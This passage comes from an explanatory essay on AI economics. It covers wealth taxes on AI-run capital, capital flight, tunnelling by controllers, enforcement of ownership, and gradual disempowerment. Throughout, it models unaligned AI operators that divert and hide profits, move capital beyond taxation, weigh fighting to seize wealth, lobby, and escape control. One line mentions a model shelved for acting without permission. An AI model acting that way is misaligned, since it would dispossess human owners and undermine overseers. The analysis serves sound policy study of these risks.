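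Let $\beta$ now be the weight people give to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's, and let wellbeing depend on the logarithm of consumption. The tax affects lifetime wellbeing only through

$$\frac{\ln\tau}{1-\beta} + \frac{\beta\,\ln(1-\tau)}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

The first term is the gain from a bigger harvest every year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. Their sum is largest when $\tau = 1-\beta$, the human discount rate, which economists commonly estimate at around 4%. Neither the AI's productivity nor its goals affect this value of $\tau$.

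The 4% tax applies to the whole capital stock, not just the year's income. If 100 of capital becomes 120 after the AI's own spending, the tax takes 4.8, or 24% of the gain of 20, and the stock grows by 15.2%. If people are less willing to wait for consumption, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate rises to about 11%, which takes 12.7 in the first year and leaves growth of 7.3%. The 4% tax pays people more from about the fourteenth year.

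The result is surprisingly good for people who own nothing. If a non-profit ran the same capital purely for human benefit, it would also pay out 4% of its resources a year. The AI's property rights would leave people worse off only by what the AI spends on itself. But the AI in the model never resists the tax. It spends the same fraction of its resources at any tax rate, can't move its capital elsewhere, and doesn't hide any. The model also treats all people as one person, so it doesn't cover how the money is divided among them.

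Korinek and Lockwood expect first taxes on wages and then taxes on consumption to fail as AI advances. A consumption tax works well while people spend the income from capital, but an AI that reinvests nearly everything it earns pays little of it.

### Who pays and who spends

The effect of a tax on the human share $h$ depends on who pays and on what people do with the money. The table shows the human share after 50 years of a 2% annual wealth tax, starting from 90%. The state pays all the proceeds to people, and there are no other gaps.

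| Who pays | People spend the proceeds | People save the proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | 90% | 96% |
| Human owners only | 77% | 90% |
| Unaligned owners only | 96% | 96% |

A tax on human owners lowers the human share only if it leads people to spend money that would otherwise have been saved. Reducing inequality among people can therefore conflict with preserving the human share. Trammell and Patel recommend a high and progressive tax on capital to limit that inequality, and they accept that it would discourage saving and slow growth. The rich save more than the poor, so redistributing their wealth to people who spend more of it widens the spending gap between humans and unaligned AI, unless the AI is taxed too. Taxing large inheritances should do less harm, because about half of the money people bequeath is money they didn't live to spend.

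A tax on unaligned owners can also limit the loss from a leak. If each year 1% of human wealth leaks to unaligned AI and the AI pays 4% of its wealth in tax to people who spend the money, the human share settles at 75%, the same as if the AI spent that 4% itself. If people save the money, the share settles at 80%. The tax raises little at first, though, because an AI with 1% of all wealth pays only 0.04% of all wealth a year.

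### Capital that can leave

Owners can avoid a tax by moving their capital somewhere that doesn't levy it. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason why states already tax income from capital at lower rates than wages. People care much more about where they live than about where their machines are. An unaligned AI may not care where it lives, so it could avoid residence-based taxes that people would still pay, as in the row of the table where only human owners pay.

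Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital even more mobile. Owners rarely move a factory abroad, but they can build the next one elsewhere. If an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries responds to a tax increase in one by putting all new investment in the other, the capital there doubles in about a decade at a 5% return, and within a year at a 100% return. Capital shifts faster still when machines wear out quickly. AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, so a country where nobody replaces them loses about half the value of its chip stock in two years. Robot factories also don't need a trained local workforce, and some may end up in international waters or in space, outside any state's reach.

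States could agree on a common tax rate and punish havens that undercut it. In 2010 the United States made Swiss banks give up their secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that didn't report American customers. The threat worked because Switzerland's economy is small. Trammell and Patel warn that a tax haven in an automated world might attract so much capital that its economy outgrew those of all the states that wanted to punish it. They have some hope that AI could catch cheating quickly and make threats of punishment credible.

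Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and nobody would be willing to own them if a tax took more than they earn.

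## Whether ownership is honoured and gives control

When a state taxes capital, it takes part of the owner's income but leaves their claim to the capital in place. Passive owners need that claim to hold year after year, even though the operators may be far more capable than they are. Some owners would also prefer that aligned AI run the economy, and dividends don't give them that.

### What makes an operator pay

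Most savers hold shares through a chain of records. A broker's records list the saver, a central depository's records list the broker, and the company's register lists the depository or its nominee. Dividends are paid down the same chain. If a declared dividend doesn't arrive, the saver can complain to a regulator or sue, a court can order payment, and bailiffs or police can seize property from anyone who ignores the order. But courts rarely force a board to declare a dividend. Shareholders are protected against insiders secretly taking company money mainly by auditors, votes to replace directors, and lawsuits against directors who enrich themselves.

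A lease is easier to enforce, because the owner knows straight away whether the fee arrived and can demand the machine back if it didn't. Getting it back may still take a court order and somebody able to enter the plant. If the operator's robots guard the plant, the police would need robots capable of overcoming them.

AI could do much of this work, and might do it well. An AI auditor could read every invoice instead of a sample, and AI could help savers sue when they can't afford a lawyer. The danger is that one AI ends up doing several of these jobs. Suppose the registry, the auditor and the court each miss one theft in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one theft in a thousand gets past all three. If all three run on the same AI, with the same blind spots or the same reason to ignore theft, closer to one in ten does. The alignment tax applies here too, since an aligned auditor may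 be worse at accounting than the operator it has to catch.

Enforcement could also fail all at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that human ownership ends, and nothing else changes. The chance that people still own their 99% after a century is about 37%, so the expected human share is about 36%, the same as after a century of 1% leakage. A yearly chance $p$ of losing everything lowers the expected share as fast as a leakage rate of $p$. But leakage leaves people with 36% for certain, while a risk of sudden loss leaves them with either 99% or nothing. Most people would prefer the certain 36%, so a small risk of expropriation is worse than its effect on the expected share suggests.

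### Losses where protection is weak

Economists call it tunnelling when the people who control a company move its money to themselves. They can do this through salaries, cheap personal loans, or deals at artificial prices with other companies they own, like the chief executive's overpriced supplies in the earlier example. Much of this is legal in most countries.

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, model the choice that such a person faces. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the company's shares that the controller owns and $d$ the fraction of profits that the controller diverts. Hiding the diversion costs money, because it takes intermediary companies and legal risk, and it costs more where the law protects shareholders better. With a strength of protection $k$, and a cost that rises with the square of $d$, the controller's gain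 from each unit of profit is

$$\alpha(1-d) + d - \tfrac{1}{2}k d^2, \qquad \text{which is largest at} \qquad d = \frac{1-\alpha}{k}.$$

The first term is the controller's part of the dividends, the second is the diverted money and the third is the cost of diverting it. Better protection reduces diversion. So does a larger stake, because more of the diverted money would already belong to the controller.

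An unaligned AI operator with no shares has $\alpha = 0$. If $k$ is 10, it diverts a tenth of the profits, which is 1.1 a year on 100 of capital that yields 11. It spends half of this on hiding the diversion and keeps 0.55. If it saves what it keeps, leakage is 0.55% a year, and the wasted half adds 0.55 points to the return gap. The human share then falls from 99% to 50% in about 98 years. If protection were half as strong, perhaps because the operator finds cheaper ways to hide money, the fall would take 49 years.

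Giving the operator shares would reduce the diversion, but it would also shrink the other owners' stake. With a tenth of the shares, the operator would divert 9% of profits instead of 10%. The other owners would then receive 90% of the remaining 91%, or about 82% of profits, compared with 90% before. They would do better to tolerate the diversion, unless the operator paid for its shares.

La Porta and colleagues tested the model on 539 large companies in 27 wealthy economies, mostly with data from 1995 and 1996. Each company had a shareholder who controlled more than 10% of the votes. They measured value by Tobin's q, the market value of a company's shares and debts divided by the book value of its assets. The median q was 1.37 among countries with common-law systems, which derive from England, and 1.20 among countries with civil-law systems, which derive from Roman law. After allowing for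 sales growth and the controller's stake, the gap was 0.28.

La Porta and colleagues call their evidence of expropriation indirect because they observed prices, not the diversions themselves. They cite case studies by Johnson and co-authors and a study of business groups by Bertrand and co-authors as evidence that tunnelling often works through deals between related companies. The pattern in prices also has exceptions. Mexico scored 1 out of 6 for shareholder rights but had a higher median q (1.64) than New Zealand (1.33), which scored 4. When La Porta and colleagues allowed for company size, the gap between the legal systems was no longer statistically significant, though their score for shareholder rights still predicted value in the fuller version of the test.

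If buyers expect insiders to take a tenth of the profits, they pay about a tenth less for the shares and still earn the normal return on what they paid. The loss falls on whoever owned the shares when protection weakened. People own nearly everything at the start of the transition, so they would bear it. If protection fell from the common-law median to the civil-law median, and share prices adjusted to match, companies would lose about an eighth of their value. Shareholders would lose a larger fraction of theirs, because lenders get paid first. Later investors would earn the normal return, but the operators would still accumulate wealth every year.

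Dyck and Zingales measured the value of control more directly in *Private Benefits of Control*, which covers 412 sales of control in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. A buyer who pays more per share for a controlling block than the market price must expect benefits that other shareholders don't get, as Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* explains. If a company has 100 shares trading at 1, and somebody pays 1.35 each for 40 of them, the benefits of control are worth 14, or 14% of the equity. The average in the study was also 14%, with a range from −4% to 65%. The value was lower where the law protected small shareholders and the state enforced it, and where newspapers circulated more widely.

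At a return of 11%, a lump sum of 14 equals about 1.5 a year forever. If unaligned AI controlled all human-owned companies on those terms and saved the proceeds, it would do more damage than the 1% leak in the earlier table. The comparison is rough because the controllers were people, and part of what they paid for may have been prestige, which can't be reinvested.

### Giving AIs a stake in the law

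Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with Trammell, argues separately that humanity's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. Shares are worthless if nobody honours them, and a state can't tax AIs that have left its legal system. He thinks the system is most likely to survive if AIs benefit from operating within it.

Patel expects people to start with a great deal of leverage because they own the computers, factories and power stations. AI companies could build their own civilisation in a desert, but they would grow much faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from people. Any AI that left would fall behind those that stayed, as long as the rules weren't too onerous. He considers this incentive more dependable than making every future AI love humanity. He compares it to Peru seeking a deal with China, where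 Peru would offer rewards for compliance and penalties for defection rather than try to make every Chinese leader fond of Peru.

Patel compares the arrangement to American pensions. A worker on a six-figure salary gives about a fifth of it to old people, most of them strangers. Few workers would give the money voluntarily, but paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. A 99% tax might push them to do one or the other, so Patel recommends taxing AIs moderately. He also recommends honouring contracts with them and attending to their welfare.

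A larger stake might make peace more attractive to AIs. Suppose AIs as a group hold 20% of all wealth, and a fight to seize the rest would destroy a quarter of everything. If they win, they have 75% of today's total, and if they lose, they have nothing. Fighting would leave them better off on average only if their chance of winning were above 27%. With a 40% stake, the chance would have to be above 53%, and with 1%, only above 1.3%. But wealth also helps to win a fight. And if people handed over a 20% or 40% stake, their own share would fall at once to 80% or 60%.

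The pension comparison is weaker than it looks. Workers expect to grow old, many have parents who draw pensions, and retired people vote in large numbers, but none of this would tie AIs to people. People's leverage also shrinks as AIs acquire their own factories. Under 1% leakage, people would own only half of all capital after 68 years, and AIs would by then give up much less by starting their own civilisation in the desert.

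In an online exchange about whether law could protect people from more powerful AIs, one participant argued that any individual is already helpless against everybody else combined, yet most people don't live in fear of losing their lives or possessions, because society enforces rules that protect them. Another asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitats. The disagreement is partly about whether AIs could drop human property rights while keeping their own. An AI that owned shares would want courts to protect shareholders, but it would need that protection to cover humans only if excluding them might later lead to excluding AIs like itself.

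### Whether an AI can own property

Patel's proposal works best if AIs can own something they would not want to lose. As of late 2026, no major legal system appears to let an AI own property in its own name. An owner has to be a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation the law recognises, such as a company. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in a 2022 law, and Utah did the same in 2024.

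An AI could still control property without owning it. A company needs human or corporate owners and usually human directors, but the directors might do whatever the AI advises. A person could hold shares for the AI in their own name. An AI could also store the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, which is all anyone needs to spend what is in it.

Whether AIs can legally own property affects leakage. As long as they can't, anything an AI keeps from human-owned capital still belongs to some person, and a court that found the money could order its return, so some of the leakage might be reversed. If the law let AIs own property, they would keep the same earnings permanently. On the other hand, an AI that could lose everything if its wealth were discovered has a strong reason to hide that wealth, move it abroad or fight, whereas an AI with secure property has a reason to defend the courts.

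Millidge recommends the opposite of Patel's proposal. He wants people to prevent AIs that can replicate, trade and support themselves from emerging, and to reserve all coherent long-term pursuit of goals for humans. He would allow short-term agents that automate a business process. He thinks there is little economic reason to build independent AIs when obedient ones are more directly useful, though competition could slowly push towards more autonomy. He also expects some AIs to escape human control eventually, so he treats the ban as a way to delay this. An escaped AI would have no legal stake to lose.

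### Losing property within the law

Owners can lose property without anyone breaking the law. In another online debate, a participant argued that companies much smarter than today's could dispossess people through manipulative advertising, small print, influence over regulators and lobbying to rewrite the law, all of which people already accept. A critic of Patel's essay similarly objected that an AI that disliked paying for people's upkeep could file lawsuits and get the rules changed instead of leaving the system.

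The participant's historical example was enclosure in England, in which landowners fenced off land that villagers had farmed or grazed in common. Parliament passed most of the acts that authorised it between about 1760 and 1830. An opponent replied that enclosure probably raised farm output a great deal, and that the following century brought the first large and lasting rise in living standards for every class. The participant answered that most of the villagers who lost their living stayed poor until they died, and that the later gains went to other people. Both can be right, because a society can do well in the long run without protecting the people whose claims it removes along the way.

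The opponent also pointed out that elites using AI to impoverish everyone else is a different scenario from AI acting against humanity. Enclosure by a human elite leaves $h$ unchanged in the share equation, but it still ruins a passive owner, who holds a share of a particular company rather than of humanity's total.

Insiders might lawfully take wealth from other shareholders through a buyout. Suppose a company is worth 100, with insiders owning 60 and the public owning 40. If the insiders arrange for another company they control to buy the public's shares for 30, the public loses a quarter of its money. Many countries let shareholders challenge the price in court, but they have to know that the offer is unfair and prove it against insiders with better lawyers and financial information. Companies could also hire their most important investors on large salaries and pay everyone smaller dividends.

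One writer expects capital to grow far more valuable after powerful AI, but thinks savers may lose theirs because they can no longer find out what is true. In the writer's example, a saver's infected computer shows invented news and a brokerage page on which a chip maker's shares have fallen to zero, and the saver can't tell whether to sell or whom to ask. The writer thinks subtler legal manoeuvres are more likely, and compares them to nobles making a kingdom's laws so complicated that other nobles lose their estates by due process. Dyck and Zingales' finding that controlling shareholders seem to take less where newspapers reach more people fits this concern. AI could also help savers check contracts or detect forgeries, so the outcome depends on whether faking or checking improves faster, which nobody knows.

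### How much control a share gives

Even owners who always get paid may have little influence over what their companies do. Millidge's fifth argument against passive ownership is that managers and founders have more power than shareholders, in law and in daily practice. Managers know the business from the inside and focus on one company, while an index fund investor owns small stakes in hundreds.

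A saver with \$100,000 in an index fund might have \$5,000 of it in a company worth \$1 trillion. If close supervision would raise the company's value by 1%, its owners together would gain \$10 billion, but this saver would gain \$50. The fund manager would gain more, but still only a small part of the total. Suppose the fund owns 8% of the company and charges 0.1% of assets a year. Its savers would gain \$800 million, but the manager's fees would rise by \$800,000 a year, so the manager has no reason to spend much more than that on supervision. A rival index fund that spent nothing would gain just as much on each share.

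Millidge concludes that ownership usually protects investors only against the worst excesses. He expects this problem to be much worse in companies founded by AIs. The AIs would probably be smarter and faster than the people overseeing them, coordinate better with one another, and work in new industries that investors don't understand. People could then lose practical control long before they lost majority ownership, even if shareholder meetings continued as before.

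This is a serious objection for someone who wants a say in how the world develops. It matters less to someone who wants only the income, as long as competition and courts still make operators pay. A landlord can collect rent without knowing how to farm. But courts answer to a state, so passive owners still have to consider how much influence they would keep over that state.

### States and culture without human workers

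*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Davidson's notes answer, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, without any AI planning a takeover. People have explicit controls over these systems, such as voting and consumer choice, and an implicit one, because the systems have always needed people to work in them. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has kept institutions roughly in line with human interests, and that AI will remove it.

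A state that relies on taxes from wages needs citizens who are healthy, educated and willing to work. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to care what citizens want. A government also has to keep enough police officers, soldiers and judges on its side, but it would have less need to if AI did their jobs. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, argues that democracy spread largely because nations that educated and empowered their citizens had stronger armies and economies than their rivals. If so, democracy might not last once states no longer need their citizens' work.

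Passive owners would have even less leverage over such a state than workers have now. Workers can strike, but an owner who sells shares in protest only transfers them to someone else, and the plant keeps running and paying taxes. A critic of Patel's essay made a similar point about his example of the United States government, which governs Apple although the country's founders never imagined such a company. The critic argued that the government still depends on people, because most of national income has gone to workers throughout Apple's existence. The critic could find few or no cases where a group lost all its economic power and kept its political power, and named the European aristocracy as a group that lost both.

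People's willingness to defend their property depends on what they believe. If AIs produce most of the writing, entertainment and even companionship that people consume, they could influence whether people think human ownership is worth keeping. Losing influence over the economy, culture or the state could also weaken people's influence over the other two. People might ask the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing them would have more and more money to influence both the state and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

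In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose power unless their AI is misaligned. He accepts that states may stop caring about citizens whose work has no value, but expects this to concentrate power in a small number of people. On culture, he thinks people who choose things that help them flourish will visibly do well and others will copy them. He doesn't claim that these arguments are conclusive.

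His main exception is the situation passive owners face, where the most productive AI is unaligned and runs their capital. His expected outcome also gives small shareholders little reassurance. If a few human leaders control the police and courts through AI, the human share could stay at 99% while everyone else's shares depended on the leaders' goodwill.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, about the pace of events. It examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and another gradual one, and finds that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer can interrupt its own work, but they lasted weeks, and a scenario that unfolds over decades could still play out despite many such pauses.

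### When every owner seeks the highest return

Passive owners would finance AI they didn't want. When returns don't diminish, unaligned operators outbid aligned ones for all capital, so aligned AI would run none of the world's wealth even if people owned 99% of it.

Suppose each owner would give up 30% of their income to live in a world where aligned AI ran everything. Switching to aligned AI would cost them only 9% if they all did it together, but an owner who switches alone loses the 9% and changes almost nothing. As with pollution, each owner therefore has good reason to buy an index fund, even though they would all be better off if everyone switched.

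Running the capital would also give the operators spending power, since they would choose suppliers, decide what to build and pay for lobbying. If they spent 1% of the companies' income on politics, they would be using shareholders' money, possibly to weaken shareholders' rights.

The choice could also become harder to reverse. Operators probably improve with experience, and developers of aligned AI would have few customers to pay for better versions. If aligned AI fell out of use, a single dominant operator would no longer have to compete with it, and could pay owners little more than human managers would earn for them. Index investors who never considered alignment would then lose most of their income because other investors hadn't considered it either.

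### Voting, exclusion and contract terms

A shareholder who votes for aligned AI pays the cost only if the motion passes, and then all the other shareholders pay too. People who would never give up 9% of their income alone might therefore vote to do it together.

Shareholders don't always have votes in proportion to their money, though. In La Porta and colleagues' sample, the controlling shareholder had on average 39% of the votes but a right to only 29% of the profits. In the Netherlands the averages were 70% and 33%. The sample left out companies without a controlling shareholder, and the figures are three decades old, but they show that the other shareholders can supply most of the money and still be outvoted.

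A single company that votes for aligned AI also becomes a takeover target. If its yearly profit falls from 11 to 10 and investors expect an 11% return, its value falls from 100 to about 91. A bidder who plans to bring back the unaligned operator can offer 95 and still gain, because the company would then be worth 100 again. To keep the aligned AI, the shareholders have to refuse that offer and every later one.

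Index funds could avoid this by voting the same way at every company they own. No listed company would then fall behind another, although private companies and those owned by AI would still use the more productive operators. People would give up 9% of their output, but their share of wealth would fall as slowly as under the earlier one-point return gap. That is better for them than 1% leakage. However, a few fund managers would be deciding how most of the economy operates on behalf of millions of savers, and competition authorities might object to so much coordination.

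Excluding firms is simpler because an owner needs nobody's agreement, but it may change nothing. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, unaligned operators run 60 of 100 units of capital, aligned ones run 40, and both pay 8%. The table shows what happens when some owners refuse to let unaligned operators use their capital.

| Capital of owners who refuse | Capital run by unaligned operators | Return to those who refuse | Return to everyone else |
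|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | 60 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 50 | 50 | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| 70 | 30 | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| 99 | 1 | 5.1% | 11.0% |

Refusal has no effect up to 40 units, because other owners' capital moves to the unaligned operators and replaces what was withheld. Beyond 40 units it works, but each additional owner who refuses lowers the return of those who have already refused and raises the return of those who haven't. In the last row, all human owners refuse and the remaining unit belongs to unaligned AI. The AI then earns nearly 6 points a year more than people, at least until its growing capital lowers its return. Exclusion at that scale keeps aligned AI in charge of almost everything for a time, but people lose far more of their future share than they would through a vote among companies with constant returns.

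As a middle option, an owner could lease a plant to an unaligned operator on condition that it opens its accounts to inspection, doesn't lobby, doesn't copy itself onto the plant's computers and leaves certain decisions to an aligned AI. If these terms cost the operator 0.3 a year, competing operators would offer 10.7 instead of 11, still more than the 10 from a fully aligned operator. The owner might get much of what they wanted from aligned AI for less than a third of the alignment tax.

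The terms protect only against what the owner thinks to forbid and can check. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went ahead with work without permission, and an owner would have to catch an operator doing the same before enforcing the lease. A ban on lobbying also protects every owner's property, but the owner who insists on it pays the whole 0.3, so individuals will insist on such bans too rarely.

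A law could put the same terms into every lease, so no owner would lose by asking for them. Patel warns that strict or unpredictable rules, such as a different set in each American state, could drive the fastest growth to a country with no controls. Capital that stayed would then earn less than capital abroad, widening the return gap by the difference. Terms that cost operators 0.3 a year might not make many of them move, but a requirement to use only aligned AI would cost them the full 1.
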